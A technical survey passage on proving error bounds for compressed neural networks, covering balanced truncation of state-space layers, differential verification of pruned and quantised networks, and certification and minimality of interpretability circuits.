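*Laughing Hyena Distillery* (Massaroli, Poli and colleagues, 2023) shows how suddenly a compressed language model can fail. Hyena models use long convolutions, in which each output is a weighted sum of all earlier inputs. The paper replaces each convolution's list of weights with a small recurrence that approximates it. The distance between the original weights and those the recurrence produces bounds the error of that one convolution. That distance alone doesn't bound the layer's error, because Hyena also multiplies the convolution's input and output by other signals computed from the text.

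With 16 state variables per recurrence, the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 43.1%, compared with 43.2% for the original. With 8, its accuracy was zero, though it lost only 1.4 percentage points on another test. The Hankel singular values had suggested that about 16 variables would be enough, so they were useful for choosing a size even without a bound for the network.

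### A bound for the whole network

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, prove a bound on the error in the final output. The theorem covers networks whose layers each have a stable recurrence with a diagonal matrix A and start from a zero state. Each layer's output may contain linear and quadratic terms in the state, as in an S5 layer whose activation function squares its input. A residual connection and layer normalisation follow, and the input has a fixed number of tokens, L.

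Two sets of numbers describe such a layer completely. The first, h₁, is the linear part's response to a single pulse, and the second, h₂, is the quadratic part's response to pairs of pulses. Write ‖h₁‖ and ‖h₂‖ for the square roots of their sums of squares over L tokens. The error of layer i, written dᵢ here, combines the differences between the original and reduced layers:

dᵢ² = ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖².

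A computer can find dᵢ from equations similar to the Lyapunov equations, without running the network on any text.

Suppose that no layer's input, in either network, has a size above b over the whole sequence. For a network with N layers, the output error at any token is then at most

b√(1 + b²) × (G₁d₁ + G₂d₂ + … + G_N d_N),

with the weights

Gᵢ = ω^(N−i+1) × gᵢ₊₁ × … × g_N,  gⱼ = 1 + √L(‖h₁‖ + 2b‖h₂‖).

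Here ω is the largest Lipschitz constant of the normalisation steps, and gⱼ is computed from h₁ and h₂ of the original layer j. The theorem is the composition rule from the previous section with explicit constants. The 1 in gⱼ comes from the residual connection, and the rest bounds how much the recurrence can amplify an error in its input.

An error in the first layer passes through every later layer, so G₁ contains the factors of all those layers, while G_N contains only one ω. Each gⱼ is at least 1. Sakamoto and Sato show that ω is close to the largest learned scale divided by √ε, where ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero, so ω is usually far above 1. The weights therefore decrease with depth, and Sakamoto and Sato recommend keeping more state variables in the early layers.

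This ordering holds for the bound but may not hold for the network's actual errors, because the 1 from the residual connection keeps the bound from reflecting any shrinking in later layers.

The weights don't depend on the reduced layers, so once someone has chosen how many variables each layer keeps, minimising the bound only requires making each dᵢ as small as possible. In practice, the theorem therefore helps with choosing how many variables to keep in each layer.

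### The IMDb experiment

Sakamoto and Sato tested this on a network for IMDb reviews. The network had four layers of 128 state variables, 64 channels and input sequences of 4,096 characters. They reduced each layer with a version of balanced truncation for limited time spans and quadratic outputs, and didn't retrain the network. The middle column gives the weighted sum of layer errors as a relative error.

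| Variables kept in layers 1 to 4 | Weighted sum of layer errors | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128, 128, 128, 128 (original) | 0 | 86.66% |
| 96, 48, 36, 12 | 0.0024 | 86.68% |
| 64, 32, 24, 8 | 0.022 | 86.27% |
| 32, 16, 12, 4 | 0.31 | 82.13% |
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 0.63 | 76.15% |

The last two networks have the same number of parameters, and the one with more variables in its early layers is six percentage points more accurate. The network in the second row has 83,650 parameters, 60% fewer than the original's 207,490.

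Further reducing the weighted sum with a gradient method made little difference. The method raised the accuracy of the second-row network to 86.69%. For the network with 32, 16, 12 and 4 variables, it lowered the sum by about 2%, but accuracy fell to 81.38%.

The pattern was similar for a language model with eight layers of 256 variables. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 42.12. Keeping 160 variables in every layer raised the perplexity to 43.83. A network of the same size with more variables in the early layers had a perplexity of 42.87. Keeping only 96 variables per layer raised the perplexity to 111.93.

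### How large is the bound?

Sakamoto and Sato don't report the bound's value beside the observed error. An appendix plots the bound with the mean and largest errors on the test reviews, but divides each curve by its own value for one of the reduced networks, so the plot doesn't show how much larger the bound is than the errors. All three curves fall as the networks keep more variables in their early layers, and the bound falls fastest. They write that the bound can be "highly conservative in magnitude" and don't claim that it is tight.

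A rough calculation suggests that the bound is vacuous for a network of this shape. Suppose the normalisation steps have learned scales of 1, no biases and ε = 10⁻⁵. A normalised vector with 64 entries then has a length of at most 8, so a layer's input over 4,096 tokens has a size of at most 8 × √4,096 = 512. If b = 512 and ‖h₁‖ and ‖h₂‖ are both 0.1 in every layer, each g is 6,561, ω is about 316, and the bound multiplies the first layer's error by about 7 × 10²⁶.

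The final output is also a normalised vector, so the outputs of two such networks can never differ by more than 16 at any token. The theorem gives a tighter bound only if the first layer's error is below about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, far less than the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. For an error in the last layer, the factor is only about 8 × 10⁷, because no later recurrences amplify it.

Sequence length contributes a lot to these numbers. The proof limits the error at each token, but it estimates the next layer's response from the error over the whole sequence, which can be √L times as large. This conversion is repeated at every later layer, so with √L = 64, three later layers contribute a factor of 64³ ≈ 262,000. The limit b also grows with √L. When the quadratic terms dominate, doubling the length of the text multiplies the first layer's part of the bound by about 16.

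For the linear terms, a different estimate removes the √L. The error that a recurrence produces at any token is at most the largest error in its input times the sum of the absolute values of h₁. This sum never exceeds √L‖h₁‖. For a recurrence that decays by a factor of 0.9 per token, the sum is 10, while √L‖h₁‖ is 147 for 4,096 tokens. A similar estimate works for the quadratic terms.

The product over layers is harder to avoid. Proving that every vector has a typical size of at least 1 before normalisation would lower ω from 316 to about 1 and remove a factor of 10¹⁰. But in the example above, the bound would still multiply the first layer's error by about 7 × 10¹⁶.

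### When the coefficients depend on the input

Mamba, a later architecture, computes some of its coefficients from the current token. One state variable of a Mamba layer follows

x_t = e^(−αΔ_t)x_{t−1} + Δ_t b_t u_t,

and contributes c_t x_t to the output. The number α is fixed, but b_t, c_t and the step size Δ_t depend on the token. With a small step, the variable keeps its memory and nearly ignores the token. With a large step, it forgets the past and records the token.

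The classical Gramians require fixed coefficients, so they don't exist for a layer whose coefficients vary. *GHOST* (2026), a method for pruning Mamba-2 models, therefore estimates the importance of state variables from data instead of solving Lyapunov equations.

Chahine and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, which is to look for a single pair of matrices P and Q that satisfies the Lyapunov inequalities for every possible input. If such a pair exists, the bound of twice the discarded sum holds for the layer again. For the single variable above, with constant b and c and small steps, the best pair gives

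σ = (|bc|/2α) × √(Δ_max/Δ_min).

If the step size varies by a factor of 100, the bound is ten times what it would be with fixed steps. If the step can get arbitrarily close to zero, there is no finite Q, because the variable can hold its content indefinitely. The recurrent networks with stable memories had the same problem.

Chahine and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive in practice and instead balance a system with averaged coefficients. The averaged system may not be stable, and its bound doesn't apply to the real layer. On the IMDb task they reduced Mamba's state from 128 variables to about 12 with little loss, but removing variables at random worked nearly as well, so the result is weak evidence for averaging.

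Deleting one of Mamba's own state variables has a simpler error bound. Each step replaces a fraction 1 − e^(−αΔ) of the old content, and for small steps the new content is proportional to the same fraction. The state therefore never exceeds about max|bu|/α for any sequence of steps, even if the step size can approach zero. Deleting the variable changes the recurrence's output at any token by at most about max|c| × max|bu|/α. The maxima are finite because normalisation limits the layer's input. Adding these bounds over all deleted variables gives a certificate for one layer, but it may be loose because it ignores cancellation between them.

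*An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) computes the exact error from deleting state variables in a Mamba layer on a particular text. The variables don't interact, so the layer's output is a sum of their separate contributions. For each stretch of text, the method stores the products of every pair of contributions, summed over tokens. Adding the entries for any set of variables gives the squared error from deleting that set. In 4,464 tests on running models, the predicted and actual errors typically differed by about one part in a million. These errors are for one layer on text the model has already processed, so they don't bound the error on other text.

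Balancing is easier in Mamba-2 because all the state variables in a head decay at the same rate, so rotating the state leaves the recurrence unchanged. In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) record the vectors b_t that write to the state and the vectors c_t that read from it over 4,096 tokens. They use the averages of b_t b_tᵀ and c_t c_tᵀ as Gramians to choose the rotation, then drop the weakest directions.

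Halving the state this way raised perplexity by 0.3 points on average across models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 for *GHOST*. The compressed models kept 97% of the original models' ability to recall five-digit sequences from the context.

At a quarter of the original state size, the results depended heavily on how much state each layer kept. Giving every layer the same number of directions preserved only 5% of the recall. Distributing the same total according to the singular values preserved 77% and raised perplexity by 7%. In some comparisons, perplexity differed by only 2% while recall differed sixfold. Perplexity averages over all tokens, few of which depend on exact recall, so a large loss of recall barely changes it.

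Shang and colleagues give no error bound. Their method is exact for a token whose read vector lies entirely in the kept directions, but a rare token that uses a dropped direction may not appear among the 4,096 tokens.

### What a reduced state explains

A reader can work out from a reduced layer with fixed coefficients how long the layer retains information about past inputs. After balanced truncation, Schwerdtner and colleagues change coordinates again so that the remaining variables don't interact. Each variable then has its own decay rate and, in many cases, an oscillation frequency. If a layer has four such variables, a person can list the time spans over which the layer averages its input.

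The list doesn't show what information the layer stores. In the IMDb network, each variable mixes 64 input channels, and its meaning depends on what earlier layers have written to those channels. The compressed network that matched the original's accuracy still has 192 state variables and 83,650 parameters. Its state variables are new, as in the two-variable example. *AIRE-Prune* (2026) avoids creating new variables by deleting state variables from the original network one at a time. This keeps the remaining variables recognisable but loses the error guarantee of balanced truncation.

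In Mamba-2, individual variables are a poor guide to what the layer uses. Shang and colleagues compared the original variables with the 64 directions that balancing selects out of 128. The best 64 variables captured only about 70% of those directions, while 64 random directions captured 55%. They also found that a single direction typically holds 87% to 93% of the energy in a head's state. This direction lies close to the average of everything the layer writes, so it carries little information about the particular text. That information is in much weaker directions, which someone who studied only the strongest one would miss.

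An accurate list of important variables for Mamba may also apply to only one kind of text. Bhattacharya found that the variables carrying a layer's output differed between prose, computer code and technical writing. In the most affected layers, keeping a fixed half of the variables caused about twice as much error as choosing the half separately for each passage. Most of the difference between kinds of text came from the write vectors b_t, and almost none came from the step size, which researchers usually regard as the source of Mamba's selectivity.

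## Can a smaller network be proved close to the original?

The bounds for deep networks in the last two sections multiply a worst case for each layer, and the product soon becomes too large to be useful. Neural network verifiers avoid much of this looseness by working with the exact weights and one particular input domain. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove a property for every input in a domain or to find an input that violates it. To compare networks f and g, one can join them into a single network that outputs f(x) − g(x), then use a verifier to try to prove that this output stays between −δ and δ.

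A network with two neurons is enough to compare the main methods:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The smaller network drops the second neuron, so g(x) = ReLU(x). The true difference is 0.1·ReLU(x − 0.5), which reaches its maximum of 0.05 at x = 1.

### Exact solving

Once we fix which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and a linear program finds the largest difference exactly. Exact methods therefore search over combinations of on/off states. In the example, only three combinations occur. The largest difference is 0 for x below 0, 0 for x between 0 and 0.5, and 0.05 for x above 0.5.

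An exact method gives a bound with no looseness, but the number of on/off combinations doubles with every neuron. Two networks of 300 neurons each have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations together. Solvers skip most of them, for instance when simple bounds show that a neuron stays on or stays off across the whole domain. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, note that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a tolerance is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can be fast on every pair of networks unless P = NP. Smooth functions such as GELU and softmax don't break into linear pieces, so they can't be split into cases this way.

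### Interval bounds

The sound method that requires the least computation finds a lower and an upper limit for each neuron from the limits in the previous layer. This takes about as much work as running the network twice. In the example, f lies between 0 and 1.05 and g between 0 and 1. Subtracting the intervals puts f − g between −1 and 1.05, so the certified tolerance is 1.05, which is 21 times the true error.

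The figure of 1.05 corresponds to f receiving x = 1 while g receives an x of 0 or less. Intervals allow this because they don't record that both networks have the same input. Splitting the domain into short pieces helps, but certifying a tolerance of 0.06 this way takes 200 equal pieces. Splitting each of ten inputs this finely would produce about 10²³ pieces.

### Linear relaxations and branching

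Most leading verifiers bound each neuron by linear functions instead of fixed numbers. If a ReLU's input s can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output lies below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) and above the line αs for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has bounded the network's output by a linear function of its input, which is easy to maximise over a box.

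In the example, the upper lines give f(x) ≤ 0.525x + 0.525, and the lower line for g with α = 0.525 gives g(x) ≥ 0.525x. Subtracting the second bound from the first cancels the terms in x and leaves a tolerance of 0.525. This is half the interval bound but still ten times the true error, because the bounds allow f's copy of ReLU(x) to take the value on its upper line while g's copy takes the value on its lower line at the same x.

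The verifier α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it improves its linear bounds by gradient ascent, including by choosing slopes such as α. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into one case where a neuron is on and another where it is off. The β in its name refers to the step that adds the conditions from these splits to the linear bounds.

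Splitting the example at x = 0 gives the exact answer. For negative x, every neuron is off. For positive x, both copies of ReLU(x) equal x and cancel. The upper line for the remaining neuron is then 0.05x, which is at most 0.05. Larger networks may need splits on thousands of neurons, so the running time is again exponential in the worst case, but stopping early still gives a sound bound.

### Following the difference through the layers

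In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried to prove with two existing verifiers that the outputs of two identical networks agree. One verifier ran out of time after several hours, and the other couldn't have found the proof however long it ran. The paper's own tool found it in less than a second.

ReluDiff pairs each neuron of f with its counterpart in g and bounds the difference between the two, along with their values. Let h and ĥ be the activations that enter a layer in f and g, and W and Ŵ the weights. Then

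Wh − Ŵĥ = W(h − ĥ) + (W − Ŵ)ĥ.

The first term carries the old difference forward, and the second adds the new one. If the inputs to two paired ReLUs differ by d, their outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. A removed neuron has no counterpart, so its whole output counts as a difference.

In the example, the two copies of ReLU(x) have the same input, so their difference is zero. The removed neuron contributes between 0 and 0.05. A single pass with plain intervals therefore proves the exact tolerance without splitting.

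Paulsen and colleagues also give an example with four hidden neurons, where g rounds f's weights to whole numbers. Computing intervals for each network separately bounds the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Joining the networks and using linear expressions narrows the range only slightly, from −21.36 to 19.13, while tracking the difference itself gives −0.53 to 6.81. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test problems, and no other tool proved more than 413.

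### Quadratic constraints

Another way to relate neurons to each other uses products. If y = ReLU(s), then y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) = 0, and these three conditions describe ReLU exactly. The products also allow conditions that link neurons in different networks. Let y₁ and y₂ be the neurons of f and z the neuron of g. Since z and y₁ − x are both nonnegative, so is their product, and the same goes for y₁ and z − x. Therefore

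(y₁ − z)² = y₁x + zx − 2y₁z = −z(y₁ − x) − y₁(z − x) ≤ 0.

A square can't be negative, so y₁ = z. The constraints prove that the two copies agree.

For the removed neuron, y₂² = y₂(x − 0.5) ≤ y₂x ≤ ½(y₂² + x²), so y₂² ≤ x² ≤ 1 and the tolerance is 0.1. These constraints can't prove a smaller tolerance because they allow values that no real input produces. Adding the product constraint y₂(1 − x) ≥ 0 gives y₂² ≤ 0.5y₂ and the exact tolerance of 0.05.

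A computer finds such arguments by choosing a multiplier for each constraint so that a weighted sum proves the bound. The sum is a quadratic expression whose sign can be checked from the eigenvalues of a matrix. Choosing the multipliers is therefore a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers handle. The matrix has a row for every neuron in both networks, so the computation required rises steeply with network size.

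| Method | Tolerance proved in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.05 | About two runs of each network |
| Linear relaxation of the joined network | 0.525 | Several passes through the network |
| Quadratic constraints linking the networks | 0.1 | A semidefinite program over all neurons |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 0.05 | Can double with each further split |
| Intervals on the difference | 0.05 | A few runs of each network |
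| Exact solving | 0.05 | Exponential in the worst case |

### Choosing the smaller network's weights

The methods above need someone to propose g first. *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (Drummond, Turner and Duncan, 2021) applies model reduction, an idea from control theory, and uses a semidefinite program to choose g's weights and bound the error at the same time.

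They stack all hidden activations of f into one vector v, which turns the whole network into a single equation:

v = φ(Wv + W₀x + b),  f(x) = W_f v + b_f.

Here φ is the activation function, and W contains each layer's weights in a block below the diagonal, so that each layer reads only from the one before. The smaller network has the same form with a shorter vector w:

w = φ(Ψw + Ψ₀x + β),  g(x) = Ψ_f w + β_f.

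Input limits, properties of φ and the squared error are all quadratic in the combined list (x, v, w, 1). For ReLU, Drummond and colleagues use the conditions from the example, including the products across networks. For tanh and the sigmoid they use weaker facts, such as limits on the slope and the output. The program then looks for multipliers and weights such that

input terms + activation terms + ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² − γₓ‖x‖² − γ ≤ 0

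for every value of the list. The first two groups of terms are nonnegative whenever the values come from a real input in the domain. The squared error is then at most γₓ‖x‖² + γ throughout the domain, and the program makes a weighted sum of γₓ and γ as small as it can.

Because g's weights and the multipliers are both unknown, their products in the condition make the problem non-convex. Drummond and colleagues tie some multipliers to others through fixed matrices that the user chooses, then treat each remaining product as a single new variable. This restores convexity but excludes some solutions, so the program may miss the best g and return a looser bound. When g is already given, as with a circuit, its weights are constants and this step is unnecessary.

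Drummond and colleagues tested the method on two very small networks. The first has ten ReLU neurons with random weights and a single input between −10 and 10. They synthesised replacements with different numbers of neurons, and the certified bound held for all of them, though it was loose. The bound fell steadily as the replacement grew, and so did the worst error they observed, except at two neurons. The program minimises the bound, which doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so they recommend comparing several sizes before using one.

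The second network has four layers of four neurons. A synthesised network with three layers of three neurons followed some of the variation in the original's output. For comparison, pruning the original by deleting the 32 smallest of its 56 weights left a network that output a constant ½. This comparison puts pruning at a disadvantage, because people normally retrain a network after pruning it.

Drummond and colleagues call their results preliminary and say the number of unknowns is the main obstacle to handling larger networks. The products across networks need a multiplier for every pair of neurons, so two networks of 1,000 neurons each need at least a million. Restricting the multiplier matrices to diagonal ones saved time in the second example but changed the function that g computed. As with balanced truncation, the units of the smaller model are new, so g would need its own explanation.

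### Equivalence verification

Later work on comparing networks has mostly taken g as given and tried to reduce the computation the proof needs. Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, a tool that uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each activation as a central value plus a weighted sum of noise terms between −1 and 1. Because neurons can share noise terms, zonotopes keep correlations between neurons that intervals lose. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference.

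VeryDiff proved 150 problems and α,β-CROWN proved 121 on pruned versions of ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. On networks that recognise handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 and α,β-CROWN proved 175. Most of the gain on the digits comes from the third zonotope, since VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many of those problems with it as without it. VeryDiff's advantage shrinks as the difference between the two networks' weights grows, and α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples on the digits.

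Bounding the difference doesn't help prove that both networks always pick the same class, because even a tiny difference can change the answer where f's top two classes are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where f is confident. If f gives a class at least 90% probability, that class leads every other by at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2 logits, so a tolerance of 1.09 per logit guarantees that g agrees. On networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. These properties cover wide ranges of inputs, while most earlier work covered small regions around individual data points.

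### Pruned and quantised networks

Pruning most closely resembles the way an explanation discards components. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) compares pruned networks with their originals by inserting zeros for missing neurons, so that every neuron has a counterpart. Its largest network has five layers of 2,048 neurons and classifies small photographs. For a version with 1% pruned, the paper uses *NeuroDiff* (2020), a refinement of ReluDiff, to prove a tolerance of 0.015 while 30 randomly chosen pixels each vary by up to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 15% pruned and a tolerance of 0.12, the allowed variation is 0.37. The other pixels stay fixed, so each proof covers only a small part of the possible images.

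Li and colleagues also propose a weaker guarantee that applies to 99.99% of the inputs in a region, which raised the two limits to 0.50 and 0.44. The gain is modest, and the remaining 0.01% may contain the failures an auditor is looking for.

Quantisation keeps every neuron but stores weights and activations with fewer bits. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) bounded its effect on ten ACAS Xu networks around one test input. They computed separate zonotopes for the original and quantised networks, added linear constraints to tighten them, and subtracted one from the other. QEBVerif, an earlier tool, tracks the difference between the two networks directly. The table shows the average width of each method's proven error interval.

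| Each input may vary by | Separate zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif's symbolic method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.023 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 0.051 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 0.102 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Separate zonotopes are tighter on small domains, but their bounds grow by a factor of 500 from the first row to the last. When inputs varied by 0.074, these bounds differed by less than 0.3% between 6-bit and 10-bit networks. The true error should fall as the number of bits rises, so nearly all of the bound at that size is probably looseness. Debbas and colleagues also tried giving both unconstrained zonotopes the same input noise terms, but this barely changed the average width (361.2 compared with 361.1). Similarly, sharing the input in the small example reduced the tolerance only to 0.525, and reaching the exact value of 0.05 also required pairing the neurons.

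Closed formulas take even less computation. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) bounds each layer's pruning error by the norm of the change in its weights times the largest activation that can reach it, then carries these errors forward with the composition rule. If the resulting bound is τ, and a verifier shows that the correct class leads by more than 2τ in the pruned network for a set of inputs, the original network must also classify those inputs correctly. The pruned network can therefore replace the original in a robustness proof if τ is small, but τ is hard to keep small in deep networks. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) derives a similar formula for quantisation, but replaces each layer's norm with the number of inputs times the largest weight. For 512 inputs and a largest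 weight of 0.1, this allows each layer to amplify errors by a factor of about 51.

### Merging neurons

Some methods build the smaller network in a way that guarantees how its output relates to the original's. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons and combines their weights so that the merged network's output is never lower than the original's. Any upper limit proved for the merged network therefore holds for the original. If the merged network is too inaccurate to prove the limit, the method undoes some merges. In an example from *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), the original outputs −6 on one input and the merged network outputs 6. Splitting one merged neuron lowers the merged network's output to 1.

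This guarantee is one-sided, because the merged network's output may be far above the original's. A tolerance also needs a second network whose output lies below the original's. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation that freezes a neuron at a constant, using an upper bound on its value if the neuron pushes the output up and a lower bound if it pushes the output down. This is patching with a constant, except that the direction of the error is known in advance.

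Bisimulation, an idea from the theory of computation, can be used to find neurons that compute the same thing. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) groups neurons that have equal biases and receive equal total weight from each group in the previous layer. Merging such a group doesn't change the network's output. Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates, so the paper also allows small mismatches and bounds the resulting error in terms of their size. *DeepAbstract* (2020) instead merges neurons whose activations are close on a dataset, though they may differ on other inputs.

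*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) bounds the error of a small network produced by any compression method. It joins the small network to the original and computes the range of the difference between their outputs. For a random network with five layers of 50 neurons and a replacement with two layers of 10, the certified error was 26.12. Whether that is large depends on the range of the original's outputs, but the example shows that almost any pair of networks can have a certificate, even a pair that isn't close.

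### How large the networks can be

The 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. Its 18 problems had a total time limit of six hours, or about 20 minutes each. Its inclusion means only that tools attempted these problems, not that they solved them. One benchmark consisted of small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Another consisted of image-generating networks that used convolutions and vision transformers and had between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Most of the benchmarks also concern a single network, although a new specification format in 2026 can express properties of several networks at once. The pruned photograph classifier, with about 10,000 neurons, is large for a worst-case comparison of two networks.

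*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) handles much bigger models, but it checks whether two programs compute the same function, by matching their operations through rewrite rules. This method can show that an optimised version of a model is faithful to the original code, but not that a network with fewer components is close to the original.

### Rounding errors and bugs

A certificate usually describes the network as a function of real numbers, while the deployed model rounds after nearly every operation. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, and that an output very close to a limit can fall above or below it depending on the software or the order of operations. The competition fixes one software version and puts counterexamples that need a tolerance of up to 10⁻⁴ in a separate category. This makes results reproducible,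 but they may not hold on another machine.

If two networks differ by at most δ in exact arithmetic, and rounding moves each network's output by at most η, the deployed networks differ by at most δ + 2η. For a tolerance of 0.05 and 64-bit arithmetic, the 2η correction is usually negligible. It matters more for language models, which often run with two or three significant digits. A full certificate would also need a proof of the bound η. The verifier's own calculations also involve rounding. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the verifier PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds, but many tools don't.

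Verifiers can also contain bugs. Two researchers using an AI coding assistant took two months to build the tool that came second in 2026. If a verifier writes out its proof, a simpler program can check the result. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this to networks made smaller by merging neurons with similar bounds. It also replaces some fixed biases with intervals, so that the small network's output is a range that contains the original's. One proof shows that the small network has the property being verified, and a second shows that the range contains the original's output. An explanation needs the second proof, because the width of the range limits the error.

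## Can a circuit be certified against everything it leaves out?

A circuit is a smaller network whose weights all come from the original, so the verifiers in the previous section apply to it almost directly. The dropped components make certification harder, because the error bound depends on the values that replace their outputs. Hadad and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound a circuit's error over a region of inputs, a range of replacement values, or both at once. They also search for small circuits that satisfy the bound.

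### Input-robust and patching-robust circuits

Write f(z) for the full network's output and f_C(z | α) for the output of circuit C when its discarded components hold the values α. The circuit is input-robust on a domain Z if

‖f_C(z | α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z.

Here the input varies and α stays the same, for example zero for every discarded component.

In a patching-robust circuit, the input stays at a chosen reference x and the replacement values vary:

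‖f_C(x | α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z).

H(Z) contains every combination of values that the discarded components take when the full network processes an input in Z. If there are several reference inputs, the condition must hold for each.

Neither property implies the other. For example, if a discarded neuron always adds 5 to the output, every replacement value from H(Z) is also 5. The circuit is then patching-robust with no error, but replacing the neuron with zero causes an error of 5.

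For the reverse case, let x lie between 0 and 1, keep a neuron k = 1 − x, discard a neuron r = x, and let the output be ReLU(k + r − 1). The full network always outputs 0 because k and r add up to 1. With r set to zero, the circuit also always outputs 0, so it is input-robust with no error. But if the circuit runs on x = 0 with r taken from the input 1, then k and r are both 1, which never happens in the full network, and the circuit outputs 1.

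### The paired encoding

Hadad and colleagues check these properties by joining the circuit and the full network into a single network. For input-robustness, they place the two side by side, substitute constants for the components the circuit leaves out, and feed both the same input. With ten classes, the joined network has 20 outputs, and the verifier searches for an input in Z on which the two logits for the correct class differ by more than δ.

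For patching-robustness, the joined network has two inputs. The full network receives z, which ranges over Z, while the copy of the circuit receives x, which is fixed except for a margin of 10⁻⁵ for numerical stability. Extra connections carry the discarded components' activations from the full network into the copy. The verifier compares the copy's output with f(x), which is known in advance. The full network generates the members of H(Z), so this method doesn't require a description of the set, whose shape can be very complicated.

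Checking both properties together takes three branches. The first runs the full network on z to get the reference output, the second runs the full network on a separate input z′ to get replacement values, and the third runs the circuit on z.

In the previous section's two-neuron example, pairing the neurons of the two networks gave the exact bound, but sharing only the input did not. Pairing suits circuits because every component a circuit keeps has a counterpart with the same weights in the full network. Hadad and colleagues rely on α,β-CROWN's case splitting instead.

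### Searching for a small circuit

The search starts with the full network, which trivially has no error, and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. For each one, the verifier tries to prove that the circuit would still meet the tolerance without it. If the proof succeeds, the search removes the component. If the verifier runs out of time, the component stays.

This greedy search can stop at a circuit that is much larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, which they illustrate with a network that has two input bits and six components:

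v₁ = x₂,  v₂ = v₃ = x₁,  v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂,  v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR. The output is the XOR of all six components, which equals x₂ because the equal pairs cancel. Discarded components become zero, and a circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

| Kind of circuit | What it requires besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks it | All six |
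| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal. Without v₁ the output is always 0, and removing any one of the others leaves a term that nothing cancels. The greedy search therefore removes v₆ and then nothing else, whatever the order, and returns five components when one would be enough. To get further, it would have to remove both members of a pair at once. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a similar weakness in the criteria that researchers originally used for the IOI circuit. A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by those criteria even when a smaller circuit also meets them.

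The number of verifier queries depends on the kind of minimality required. For a network with 72 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 7 queries, and one greedy pass takes 72. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but may take as many as 2,628 queries.

### Monotonicity and blocking sets

A single greedy pass is enough for subset-minimality if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful one, and let c be a component that only the larger circuit has. When the search tested removing c, the remaining components still included the whole smaller circuit, so by monotonicity they formed a faithful circuit and the search would have removed c.

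Faithfulness with zero patching isn't monotonic. In the XOR network, v₁ alone is faithful, but adding v₂ makes the circuit unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined guarantee, with both input and replacement values varying, is monotonic if the patching domain contains the input domain and the reachable activations are closed under recombination. Closure means that if some components' values come from one input and the rest from another, some input in the domain produces the whole mixture.

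When c joins the circuit, its value no longer comes from the patching input z′, though the values of the remaining discarded components still do. If some input in the domain produces this mixture, the certificate for the smaller circuit already covered it, so the larger circuit can't have a larger worst-case error.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that no smaller faithful circuit exists. Hadad and colleagues call a set of components a blocking set if no circuit without any of them is faithful. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain at least one member of every blocking set. Conversely, if a circuit is not faithful, monotonicity implies that the components outside it form a blocking set, so the circuit misses at least one blocking set entirely. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest set that includes a member of every blocking set, which computer scientists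 call a minimum hitting set. For example, if the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, the smallest faithful circuit is {a, c}.

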